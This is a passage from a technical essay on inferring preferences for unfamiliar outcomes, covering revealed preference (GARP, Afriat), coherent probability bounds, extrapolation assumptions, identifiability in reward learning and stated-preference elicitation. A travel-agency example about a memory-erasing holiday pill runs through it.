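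Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to make such forecasts without assuming any particular formula for utility. The forecast is the set of all bundles on the new budget line that a person could buy without violating GARP, given her earlier purchases. Further purchases can shrink this set. Suppose that two years ago kayaking cost 3 tokens and diving 1, and that she had 15 tokens and also bought (4, 3). At those prices, a bundle on this year's budget line with x hours of kayaking would have cost 12 + x tokens, so she could have afforded any with 3 hours or less. GARP now excludes those bundles too, leaving only bundles with between 3 hours and 4 hours 40 minutes of kayaking, which make up about 28% of the line.

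Forecasts from a few purchases are often much vaguer. In *Empirical Revealed Preference*, Crawford and De Rock (2013) illustrate how far apart the bounds on someone's preferences can be after one purchase. They note that the bounds meet only when the data cover prices and quantities without gaps. Economists can narrow the bounds with less data by estimating how spending changes with income, but those estimates are statistical evidence from outside GARP.

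### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem whose modern form is that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some non-satiated utility function explains them. A utility function is non-satiated if every bundle has a better one close by. If any such function explains the purchases, so does one that is continuous, never falls when the buyer gets more of a good, and has no increasing returns.

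The theorem also provides a calculation. For each purchase t, let q_t be the bundle and p_t the prices. We look for a utility level U_t and a positive number λ_t, roughly the value of an extra token, such that every pair of purchases satisfies

$$U_t - U_s \le \lambda_s \, p_s \cdot (q_t - q_s)$$

The last part, p_s · (q_t − q_s), is how much more bundle t would have cost than bundle s at the prices of purchase s. Suppose last year's purchase, (4, 3), has utility 0 and this year's purchase has utility U. If she buys (5, 2) this year, U has to be negative, because (5, 2) would have cost one token less than (4, 3) at last year's prices. But U also has to be positive, because (4, 3) costs one token less than (5, 2) at this year's prices, so there is no solution.

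If she buys 3 hours of kayaking and 6 of diving instead, the bundle would have cost five tokens more than (4, 3) last year. With both values of λ set at 1, U can be anything from 1 to 5. Each choice of U gives a utility function for x hours of kayaking and y hours of diving:

$$u(x, y) = \min\{\,x + 2y - 10,\;\; U + 2x + y - 12\,\}$$

Both functions fit her two purchases perfectly, because in each year no bundle she could afford has a higher utility than the one she bought. But they rank some other bundles differently. With U = 3, ten hours of diving and no kayaking has a utility of 1, which puts it above (4, 3), whose utility is 0. With U = 1, its utility is −1, which puts it below (4, 3).

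In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the theorem to test language models. If a model's choices satisfy GARP, no further test of the same choices can show that they don't maximise some utility function. But Andrews notes that this function could be a terrible one, since coherence doesn't restrict which objective explains the choices.

The theorem also needs non-satiation, a modest assumption about what people want. Without it, a utility function that gives every bundle the same value would explain any purchases. When we inferred that the holidaymaker strictly prefers her purchase to a bundle costing one token less, we assumed that she had some use for the spare token. That is usually true, but her preferences could be coherent without it.

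Now suppose that this year the resort offers paragliding for the first time. GARP excludes no bundle that contains paragliding, because an earlier purchase would have to reveal a preference over that bundle, and she has never had the chance to pass one up. GARP still excludes (5, 2), but it allows 5 hours of kayaking, slightly less than 2 hours of diving and a minute of paragliding. A thousand earlier holidays without paragliding wouldn't change this, even if they completely determined her preferences between kayaking and diving.

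All these forecasts assume that the earlier purchases satisfy GARP, and often they don't. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, checked data from an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three goods 50 times, at varying prices. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP over all 50 choices. The other 134 people's choices have no coherent extension, so there is nothing to base a forecast on. Each additional choice can narrow the forecast, but it can also violate GARP and so make the forecast impossible.

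### Bounds on probabilities and gambles

The same reasoning applies to beliefs, where it has a longer history. Suppose a customer puts the chance of rain at 0.7 and the chance of a delayed flight at 0.6. What probability should she give to both happening?

The probability of rain and a delay both happening can't exceed 0.6, because a delay with rain is no more likely than a delay. It can't be below 0.3 either, because the chance of rain or a delay would then be above 1. Suppose she says 0.2 and is willing to bet on either side at her stated odds. Someone sells her a $1 bet on rain for $0.70 and a $1 bet on a delay for $0.60, and buys a $1 bet on both from her for $0.20. She has paid a net $1.10. If at least one of the two happens, she gets back a net $1, and otherwise she gets nothing, so she loses at least $0.10 in every case.

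The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a person's stated probabilities avoid such a guaranteed loss exactly when we can extend them to a full probability distribution. As Dickey's *Coherent Imprecise Prevision Assessments* explains, de Finetti also showed that the coherent values for the next quantity form an interval. We can find the ends of this interval by linear programming. In the example, the unknowns are the probabilities of the four combinations of rain or no rain with delay or no delay. They must be at least zero, add up to 1 and match the customer's two figures. We then look for the smallest and largest probability of rain and delay together that these constraints allow.

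The width of the interval depends on what we ask. Suppose the customer values insurance at its expected payout. A policy that pays 100 dollars for each misfortune is worth exactly 130 dollars to her, however often rain and delays coincide. A policy that pays 100 dollars only if both happen is worth between 30 and 60 dollars. A policy that pays 100 dollars if her hotel has double-booked her room could be worth anything from 0 to 100 dollars, because nothing she has said tells us how likely she thinks that is.

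These calculations don't require exact probabilities as inputs. In *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, Lad, Dickey and Rahman extend de Finetti's result to cases in which people give only bounds, or say only which of two quantities they expect to be larger. This is useful for preference learning because people find it much easier to compare two things than to put numbers on them.

The statistician Peter Walley called the resulting interval the natural extension of a person's judgements, and was willing to leave it as an interval. In his theory, the lower end is the highest price at which the customer's judgements commit her to buying a gamble, and the upper end is the lowest price at which they commit her to selling it. For the policy against both misfortunes, they commit her to buying below 30 dollars and selling above 60, but to neither at 45. Miranda's summary of the theory shows that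 a set of probability distributions can also represent such judgements. The two ends are then the lowest and highest expected payouts across the set.

### Necessary and possible preferences

A customer who has never thought about forgotten holidays has incomplete preferences. She violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern completeness condition, but she hardly seems irrational for that reason. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher James Joyce (1999) replaces completeness with a weaker condition called coherent extendibility, which requires that her preferences can be completed in at least one way that satisfies the other conditions.

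The customer who put N between 0.5 and 0.6 meets this demand. She would fail it if she also preferred N to a 70% chance of Amsterdam, since no number is both above 0.7 and below 0.6. Coherent extendibility doesn't require her to adopt any of the extensions, so it gives a learner no reason to pick one for her.

*Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) presents a practical method that separates what all extensions share from what only some imply. A person compares a few alternatives, and the method considers every value function of a certain type that reproduces her comparisons. One alternative is *necessarily* preferred to another if all these functions rate it at least as high, and *possibly* preferred if at least one does. The method assumes that an alternative's value is the sum of separate values for each criterion, which coherence doesn't require, but the two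 definitions make sense for any type of value function.

In the travel example, N is necessarily preferred to a 45% chance of Amsterdam. N and a 55% chance of Amsterdam are each possibly preferred to the other.

Greco and colleagues prove that necessary preferences are transitive but may be incomplete, whereas possible preferences are complete but may not be transitive. In the travel example, a 52% chance of Amsterdam is possibly preferred to N, and N is possibly preferred to a 58% chance, but a 52% chance can't be better than a 58% chance. A learner that settled each open comparison separately could end up with a cycle, even though each of its answers was permissible. To avoid this, it has to take all its answers from one extension, which in this example means choosing a value for u.

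Older methods of this kind chose one function and ranked everything by it. Greco and colleagues object that the choice is either arbitrary or left to a user who can't easily interpret the functions. A reward model is open to the same objection when it assigns each outcome a single score. The method Greco and colleagues propose instead shows the user the necessary ranking, and she can add comparisons or dispute a result. Each comparison that didn't already follow from the others adds to the necessary preferences and removes some of the possible ones.

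They also allow her to state how confident she is in each comparison. Suppose the customer is sure that she prefers Bangkok to N, but less sure that she prefers N to an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff. The conclusion that N is worse than a two-in-three chance of Amsterdam depends only on the judgement she is sure of. The conclusion that N is better than a 45% chance also depends on the doubtful judgement, so she should trust it less.

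Even before the user has compared any alternatives, this method produces some necessary preferences. If one alternative is at least as good as another on every criterion, it is necessarily preferred. But someone must first decide which direction is better on each criterion. If the agency enters "how much of the trip the traveller remembers" as a criterion and marks more as better, a remembered fortnight in Bangkok is necessarily preferred to a forgotten one that is otherwise identical, even though no customer has expressed that preference. The preference follows from the agency's value premise that remembering more is better, which a customer who would prefer to forget her holidays could reasonably reject.

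### When a new possibility comes to light

So far, adding N has left the customer's other opinions unchanged. But hearing about a new possibility can change what people think of the old ones, so we also need to ask whether those opinions should stay the same. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give a theory of what should stay fixed. They use the example of Columbus, who presumably considered that he might reach India, turn back or sink, but could not have considered discovering a new continent.

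In their theory, a state of the world specifies which consequence each available action would have. Suppose a customer can book Bangkok or Cardiff, and either holiday may turn out good or dull. There are four states, such as "Bangkok would be good and Cardiff would be dull". Once she learns that she might also forget a holiday, each holiday has three possible consequences, so there are nine states. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't handle this change because it works by eliminating possibilities and can't add new ones.

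Karni and Vierø assume that she satisfies the conditions of expected utility theory both before and after the discovery. They add two conditions linking her earlier and later preferences. First, she ranks lotteries over the old consequences as she did before. Second, if two actions have the same consequences in all the new states, she ranks them as she did when she knew only about the old states. From these assumptions, they prove that her utilities for lotteries over the old consequences stay the same, up to the choice of zero and unit, and so do the *ratios* between the probabilities of the old states.

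Suppose the four old states had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If she now gives the five new states a total probability of 0.2, the old ones fall to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. If she gives the new states 0.5, the old ones fall to 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. In both cases, the first state remains twice as likely as the third. The theory is called "reverse Bayesianism" because it scales the old states down in proportion when new ones are added, whereas Bayesian updating scales the remaining states up in proportion when others are ruled out.

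The theory doesn't determine whether the new states should get 0.2, 0.5 or some other probability. It also leaves open how good or bad it is to forget a holiday. The new utility function has to agree with the old one on good and dull holidays, but it can give a forgotten one any value, just as u could be any number in the travel example.

Karni and Vierø acknowledge the gap in the probabilities and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar one. It doesn't prescribe a person's starting probabilities, and decision theorists infer them from her preferences. We could likewise infer the new probabilities from her preferences over actions that involve the new consequence. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the travel agency, which lacks those preferences.

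The theory's assumptions about what stays fixed are also open to question. A customer who hears about the pill may wonder why anyone would want to forget Bangkok, and conclude that a dull holiday there is more likely than she had thought. Or she may realise how much she values her memories and start to prefer whichever city gives her more of them. Her preferences could satisfy every condition of expected utility both before and after such a change. The definition of a coherent extension makes a similar assumption by requiring the ranking to keep all existing judgements. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later relaxed one part of the theory, allowing for discoveries that show some of the old states were impossible.

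### What this means for each kind of novelty

Coherence settles the most when familiar outcomes appear at new odds, because the utilities of the prizes then determine the utility of the lottery. This depends on independence, since if transitivity and completeness were the only requirements, a lottery that nobody had compared with anything could go anywhere in the ranking, just like N. Coherence settles less when familiar goods appear at new prices. In the holidaymaker example, one earlier purchase ruled out 22% of the budget line, and two ruled out 72%.

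How much existing judgements settle about new combinations of familiar features depends largely on how the agency collected them. GARP could exclude (5, 2), which the holidaymaker had never bought, because she had turned it down along with everything else she could afford. But a customer who clicks on one of two holidays turns down only the other one. If the agency has never offered anyone a winter journey to Bangkok by train, any utility for it is coherent, however much customers like its features separately.

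Collecting more judgements of the old kind doesn't help with a new feature such as forgetting. The customer could rank three thousand cities instead of three, and N could still have any utility if she remembered every trip she ranked. The agency can discover this before it sells any forgotten fortnights by calculating the range of utilities that her judgements allow. A reward model trained on the same judgements gives the fortnight one score, which doesn't show that the range was unlimited.

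## Adding assumptions that reach new outcomes

The agency needs an extrapolation assumption to give the forgotten fortnight a definite place in the ranking. An extrapolation assumption is any premise beyond coherence that extends judgements from ranked outcomes to unranked ones. It usually takes the form of a formula, a unit of measurement or a default setting in the software, and rarely looks like an opinion about holidays. We can identify the opinion behind it by asking which customers would disagree with its results.

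### Adding up the features

The most common assumption is additivity. Each feature of an outcome contributes a fixed amount, whatever the other features are:

$$u(x_1, \dots, x_n) = v_1(x_1) + \dots + v_n(x_n)$$

Suppose the agency describes holidays by city and season. A customer prefers Amsterdam in summer to Bangkok in spring, and Bangkok in winter to Cardiff in summer. These are four different holidays, so transitivity can't link the two judgements. Now write a, b and c for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and p, q and r for spring, summer and winter. If additivity holds, her judgements mean that

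$$v_1(a) + v_2(q) > v_1(b) + v_2(p)$$
$$v_1(b) + v_2(r) > v_1(c) + v_2(q)$$

When we add the two lines, v₁(b) and v₂(q) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

$$v_1(a) + v_2(r) > v_1(c) + v_2(p)$$

So she has to prefer Amsterdam in winter to Cardiff in spring, although she has never compared either with anything. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) calls this condition double cancellation and notes that no additive representation can exist without it.

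But suppose she finds Bangkok delightful in winter and unbearably hot in spring, and Amsterdam miserable in winter. Her utilities might be 6 for Amsterdam in summer, 3 for Bangkok in spring, 9 for Bangkok in winter and 7 for Cardiff in summer, which fits both of her judgements. If Amsterdam in winter gets 2 and Cardiff in spring gets 5, the conclusion is false. Her preferences are still coherent, since any utilities satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions if she ranks lotteries by expected utility. Additivity fails because she chose Bangkok in winter for how well the two go together, while the formula treats her choice as evidence that she likes winter in any city.

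In this case the agency could spot the problem, because winter improves one city and spoils another. Additivity requires separability, which means that she ranks the seasons the same way in every city and the cities the same way in every season. But double cancellation is a stronger condition, and it can fail even when separability holds. Here are one customer's utilities for nine holidays:

| | Hostel | Hotel | Palace |
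|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Two weeks | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Three weeks | 5 | 7 | 9 |

She always prefers a longer stay and a grander building. She also prefers a week in the hotel to two weeks in the hostel, and two weeks in the palace to three in the hotel. By double cancellation she should prefer a week in the palace to three weeks in the hostel, but she doesn't.

Cancellation can still rank holidays correctly when some features complement each other. If a holiday's value is its length multiplied by how much she enjoys each week, an extra week is worth more in a better hotel. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the order, so all the cancellation inferences are correct. They can fail once the agency ranks gambles. Suppose she can stay one or two weeks, and each week is worth 1 in the hostel and 2 in the hotel. A coin toss between two weeks in the hotel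 and one in the hostel has an expected utility of 2.5. A coin toss between two weeks in the hostel and one in the hotel has an expected utility of 2. Additive utilities would make the two gambles equally good, because they give the same chances of each length and each building.

One repair is to add up values for groups of features. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) uses models of this kind, in which city and season might share one term and transport have its own. Ten cities, four seasons and three forms of transport make 120 possible holidays. A fully additive model needs 17 values to rank them all, and the grouped model needs 43. But with the grouped model, the agency can no longer work out the value of Bangkok in winter from judgements about Bangkok in summer and Cardiff in winter. *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous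 product sets* (2015) instead assumes a related cancellation condition only within certain regions of the outcomes. An inference is then safe if all the holidays involved lie in one region, so someone has to find out where the regions end.

Additivity needs one comparison that involves forgetting before it can rank the forgotten fortnight, because none of the existing comparisons do. If a customer says how much worse a forgotten weekend in Cardiff is than a remembered one, the formula subtracts the same amount from any other holiday that is forgotten. Remembering a honeymoon is then worth exactly as much as remembering a fortnight of food poisoning. This follows from additivity's value premise, which is that a feature's worth doesn't depend on what comes with it. Most customers would reject that premise for memory.

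### Assuming that more is better

Monotonicity is a weaker assumption. If one outcome has at least as much of every feature as another, it is at least as good:

$$x_i \ge y_i \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; u(x) \ge u(y)$$

Monotonicity, the assumption that adding more of a good never makes a bundle worse, lets us rank some bundles that include a new good, such as the paragliding that the holidaymaker's purchases couldn't rank. Her purchases showed that she prefers four hours of kayaking and three of diving to five of kayaking and two of diving. Adding an hour of paragliding to the first bundle can't make it worse, so she should also prefer the enlarged bundle to the second. But monotonicity doesn't determine how strongly she values paragliding, so we can't use it to decide whether she should give up an hour of kayaking for an hour of paragliding.

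Monotonicity is still an assumption, even though purchases that satisfy GARP can't refute it. Afriat's theorem guarantees only that some utility function that never falls fits those purchases. If a shopper is terrified of heights and has never bought paragliding, a function that falls steeply with every minute of paragliding fits her purchases too.

A better defence of "more is better" is that she can leave the extra hour unused. That works for a paragliding voucher, but not for a pill that comes with the package, or for a third week when the flight home is already booked. When people can't decline the extra, "more is better" is an assumption about what they value.

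### Assuming that similar outcomes have similar values

If a holiday in Bangkok is good, a very similar holiday is probably good too. Gaussian processes express this assumption mathematically. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) recommends them partly because they don't assume that utility is a linear function of the features.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over possible utility functions, in which the utilities of any set of outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. As *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) explains, a function called the kernel takes the features of two outcomes and determines the covariance of their utilities. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) describes a common choice, which sets the average utility to zero before any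 data come in and uses the squared exponential kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here σ² is the variance before any data, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two lists of features, and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.

Suppose the variance and the length scale are both 1, and we learn without error that a fortnight in Bangkok has a utility of 2, where 0 is an average holiday. The utility of a holiday at distance 1 has a correlation of e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, with Bangkok's. Our best estimate of it is twice that, about 1.21, with a standard deviation of 0.80. At distance 3 the correlation is only 0.01. The estimate falls to 0.02 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1, so both are close to their prior values of 0 and 1.

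Real preference data consist of comparisons rather than exact utilities. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes a model in which a person prefers whichever item has the higher utility after random noise is added. The learner then has to approximate the posterior over utilities, but its estimates still revert to the prior far from the data.

Unlike a reward model with a single score, a Gaussian process gives an uncertainty estimate, but that estimate also depends on the prior. In the example, the model gives the distant holiday only about a 2% chance of being better than Bangkok, although coherence allowed it any utility. The 98% probability that it isn't better comes from assuming that utilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a cautious designer set the prior mean to −3, the distant holiday's estimated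 utility would be about −2.9, and her learner would avoid anything unfamiliar. This may be wise, but it assumes that unfamiliar holidays are probably bad.

Distance depends on the units used. Suppose the agency records length in weeks and price in hundreds of dollars, and a customer has rated a two-week holiday for 1,000 dollars. A three-week holiday at the same price is at distance 1 from it, with a correlation of 0.61, and a two-week holiday for 1,200 dollars is at distance 2, with a correlation of 0.14. If the agency records length in days instead, the three-week holiday moves to distance 7 and its correlation drops to almost zero. The change of units alone has made the more expensive two-week holiday the more similar of the two.

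The learner can correct for arbitrary units by estimating a separate length scale for each feature that varies in its data. Memory doesn't vary in the data, so its effect on utility depends on how the programmer codes it. If she codes remembered holidays as 1 and forgotten ones as 0, the forgotten fortnight in Bangkok is at distance 1 from the remembered one and gets a utility of 1.21. If she codes them as 3 and 0, the forgotten fortnight gets 0.02.

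The formula also pulls every estimate towards the average. If the customer hated Bangkok and gave it −2, the forgotten version gets −1.21 with the first coding, so the formula rates Bangkok higher when it is forgotten. Some customers would agree, but only by coincidence, because a blue ticket wallet coded in the same way would raise the rating by the same amount.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

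So far we have assumed that customers choose what they prefer, apart from some random error. People also make systematic mistakes, and a learner that copies these will carry them over to new outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that we can't separate preferences from mistakes just by looking for the simplest explanation of what people do.

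One model describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. R measures how good each action is in each situation, and p turns a reward function into behaviour, with whatever biases the person has. The learner knows the person's complete behaviour π, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

Suppose a customer always books Bangkok over Cardiff. Perhaps she prefers Bangkok and books what she prefers. Or perhaps she prefers Cardiff and always books what she likes less. To make this general, define the opposite planner −p as the one that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

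$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Reversing both the preferences and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. The reversed pair is also almost as simple as the original, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each pair, because it needs only two extra minus signs.

Another absurd pair combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that ignores rewards and just outputs her behaviour. Yet another gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, so that she never makes a mistake. A short program can compute her behaviour from any pair that explains it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour, and these two are hardly more complex. A sensible explanation has to specify how large each bias is, for example that an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann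 argue, without claiming a proof, that this makes the sensible explanation more complex than the absurd ones. If so, a learner that selects for simplicity would choose an absurd one.

The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer has the shortest program. It holds for languages that can express steps like negation briefly, which covers any language people would normally use. Measures that also count running time don't remove the problem.

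Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These two possible reward functions are negatives of each other. We could look at what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already assume a great deal about people when we interpret such evidence. Looking inside her reasoning might also help, if we knew which parts represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

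In the Bradley–Terry model, developers rule out the opposite explanation by assuming that β, the factor that multiplies the difference between two scores, is positive. Choices alone can't determine its sign, because β = 1 with scores r and β = −1 with scores −r predict the same choices. Nobody seriously disputes that β is positive, but people do disagree about which particular choices are mistakes. Someone who switches to the gamble in Allais's example might be confused, or she might care about certainty. Armstrong and Mindermann call the premises needed to settle such cases normative assumptions and conclude that we can't derive them from observation alone. They cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the Allais case, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. In the agency's case, calling a booking a mistake means saying that another holiday would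 have been better for the customer, which is a value premise.

All the explanations predict the same bookings, so the agency doesn't need to know which one is right if it only wants to predict bookings. It does need to know if it chooses a holiday on the customer's behalf, because sending her to Bangkok would be wrong if she really preferred Cardiff.

### Close, or overlooked?

A more ordinary error is failing to notice something. Suppose the agency offers customers a remembered and a forgotten fortnight in Bangkok at the same price, mentions the pill in the small print, and finds that half choose each. A Bradley–Terry model gives the two trips the same score, whether the customers don't care about memory or didn't read the small print.

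Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with two extra numbers for each comparison. The log odds of a choice, the logarithm of the probability of one option divided by that of the other, are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta \Delta$$

where Δ is how much better one option would seem after careful thought, β is how much attention the judge pays, and η is any habit or layout effect that favours one side. With no attention, β is 0, and the choices reveal nothing about Δ however many of them the agency collects. Xing proves that any scores at all can fit any set of choice probabilities if η can take a suitable value for each pair. A different prior over the scores or a larger reward model doesn't change this, because the ambiguity is in the data.

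Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when the majority is right in every comparison. Suppose careful judges would rank A above B above C. In practice, about 60% choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C, because the flaw in C is easiest to see next to B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first, because the large majority for B over C raises B's estimated score above A's.

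Extra measurements, such as response times, may help. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Single choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times fell from an average of 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. However, everyone in that experiment could see both bars. A customer who hasn't read about the pill is comparing what look to her like identical holidays, so she would probably take as long as she would over a real tie.

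### When the model of choice is right

Suppose the agency does know how its customers' choices depend on their preferences, and has unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what it still couldn't determine about those preferences. They study a person who moves between states by taking actions and gets a reward at each step. The value of a sequence of steps is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less.

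If people compare all possible stretches of such sequences with Bradley–Terry noise of a known size, their choices determine the reward of every possible step. The noise helps because a 73% majority for one stretch means its total reward is higher by 1, while error-free choices would show only which stretch was better. But a step that can't occur in the environment can have any reward. If people compare only complete sequences from the start, so can any step that can't be reached from the start. The learner can then also move reward between steps, as long as the totals of all complete sequences change by the same amount.

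Economists and computer scientists call this partial identifiability: the data only narrow the answer down to a set of possible answers. This does no harm while the environment stays the same, since nobody needs to know the reward of a step that never happens. But the agency is about to sell such a step. Skalse and colleagues note that if the new environment has very different reachable states, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

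A small change can cause the same problem if the learner sees only which actions people take. Imagine a mystery holiday with equal chances of sun and rain. If the learner infers from bookings that the holiday is worth 5 on average, sun and rain might be worth 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. When the agency moves the holiday to a month with an 80% chance of sun, those values make it worth 8, 5 or 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, then for any expected reward we choose, some reward function fits the old data and gives the action that expected reward. The proof requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads, as they do here. If customers also compared a sunny holiday with a rainy one, the learner could tell these possibilities apart. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments.

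People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. They first assume only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average shortfall from always choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. A system that watches her can then find good options by guessing that her last choice is best. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the system's total shortfall exceeds hers by at most 1.

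But the agency can't learn how good the other options are. Suppose there are two cities and the customer books Bangkok every time. Bangkok might be worth 1 to her and Cardiff 0, or both might be worth 0.5. She has no regrets in either case, and no estimate can be close to both possibilities, so the total error keeps growing with the number of bookings. To rank a new holiday against Cardiff, the agency needs to know how much Cardiff is worth to her, which it can't learn from her bookings.

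A stronger assumption is that her choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to several options. If they do, how often she chooses each option shows how much she values it. Suppose she eventually books Bangkok 70% of the time, Cardiff 20% and Amsterdam 10%. The gap in value between Bangkok and Cardiff is then log(70/20)/β, which is 1.25 if β is 1 and 0.63 if β is 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this case, but their guarantee applies only after she has tried every option at least once. They also concede that she would have to know her own values exactly to fit the pattern perfectly, and real people don't.

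### Training on coherent choices

Designers can also put an assumption into the training data instead of the formula. Aguiar and Kashaev did this with Chronos-2, Amazon's general model for forecasting series of numbers. They simulated 50,000 shoppers, each making 50 purchases of three goods on a fixed budget, and used 40,000 for training and the rest for validation. For each purchase, the simulator divided the budget at random and tried another random division if the result violated GARP.

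They then tested the model on the 154 people from the budget experiment described earlier. The model saw each person's first 35 choices and the coming prices, and predicted what the person would choose next. The error is the average distance between the predicted and the actual bundle:

| Choices predicted | Error before training | Error after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 1 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
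| Next 5 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| Next 10 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| Next 15 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

The 31% reduction is less impressive than it looks because the error was higher before training. After training, the error is about 14 in every row. The 31% figure also uses only one choice per person. Over ten choices, the trained model did better for 121 people and worse for 33. Its predictions were slightly better for the 20 people who satisfied GARP than for the others.

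The experiment is good evidence that simulated coherent shoppers can help to predict real people, most of whom are not fully coherent, but much weaker evidence that coherence itself helped. The simulated shoppers also spent their whole budget every time, so the model could have learned that buying more of one good leaves less for the others. They bought less of a good when its price rose, whether or not the simulator checked GARP, because a random third of a budget buys fewer units at a higher price. Aguiar and Kashaev compared the model's predictions with bundles drawn at random from each budget, which had an error of about 30, but that baseline involved no training. To isolate the effect of coherence, they would have needed to train a second copy of Chronos-2 on shoppers from the same simulator with the GARP check switched off.

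GARP usually permits many different purchases, so the forecasts also depend on how the simulator draws them. Shoppers who spent nearly everything on one good could also satisfy GARP, and a model trained on them might predict quite different choices. Aguiar and Kashaev drew the budget shares evenly at random, and so made an assumption about which coherent preferences are common.

The experiment used the same three goods throughout, so it didn't test whether the method can estimate the value of a new one. Adding a fourth good called "paragliding" to the simulator would be easy, but how much of it the simulated shoppers bought would depend on the simulator's random draws, not on whether anyone enjoys paragliding.

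## Asking people to judge an unfamiliar outcome

The agency could ask its customers how much they would pay for a fortnight in Bangkok that they will forget. Most would probably name a figure. But few have ever wondered whether a pleasant fortnight is worth anything once they have forgotten it, and they have no theory of what makes a holiday good. The figure may express an opinion they already had, or they may have made it up when they heard the question.

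The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasted two views of such answers in *Value elicitation: is there anything in there?* (1991). According to the philosophy of articulated values, people already have a value for almost anything an interviewer might mention, and the interviewer only has to ask about it without distorting it. According to the philosophy of basic values, people have some general values, such as pleasure or honesty, and settled opinions about familiar things. They have to derive answers to new questions from their general values, and those answers may vary from day to day.

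Fischhoff, in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, later divided the task into four parts. Someone has to specify the question, and the person answering has to understand its terms, work out a value for this particular case, and express it in a form such as a price. A customer can understand the pill and know how to state a price, yet still get stuck on working out the value. The forgotten fortnight is nearly as good as the remembered one if she travels to enjoy herself, but nearly worthless if she travels to have something to look back on. Most people care about both and have never had to weigh one against the other.

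The two views imply different treatments of inconsistent answers. If customers have articulated values, answers that change with the wording contain measurement error, and the agency can average it out. If they have only basic values, the average of the answers to ten wordings reflects only the choice of those ten wordings.

### Not knowing what it will be like

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul gives another reason to doubt such answers. Someone who has never tasted durian can't know what eating it is like, so she can't work out its value by imagining it. Having a child is a more serious case, because it is unlike anything the parent has experienced and may also change what she wants. Paul concludes that people can't make such choices rationally in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and judging how good it would be for them.

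Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson replied in 2017 that a person can rationally assign a value to an experience without knowing how good it will turn out to be. If she thinks durian is equally likely to have a utility of 0.9 or 0.2, its expected utility is 0.55, and she can compare that with an apple. This seems right, but a learner would have to get those probabilities from her, and if she has no idea what durian tastes like, her even odds may be as arbitrary as a price would have been. Paul suggests that people can still choose based on whether they want to find out what the new life is like. If they do, a learner that treats their choice as a judgement of that life will misinterpret it.

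The forgotten fortnight is difficult for a different reason. A customer who has been to Bangkok knows what the fortnight will be like, and she knows what it is like to have no memory of a trip. But she has no opinion on whether enjoyment counts if she can't remember it, and she can't form one by taking the trip.

### Judging without a theory

But people can often judge well without a theory. Native speakers notice that a sentence is ungrammatical before they can state the rule it breaks. Moral philosophers test theories against reactions to particular cases, and the method of reflective equilibrium, which a later section discusses, depends on giving those reactions some weight independent of the theories.

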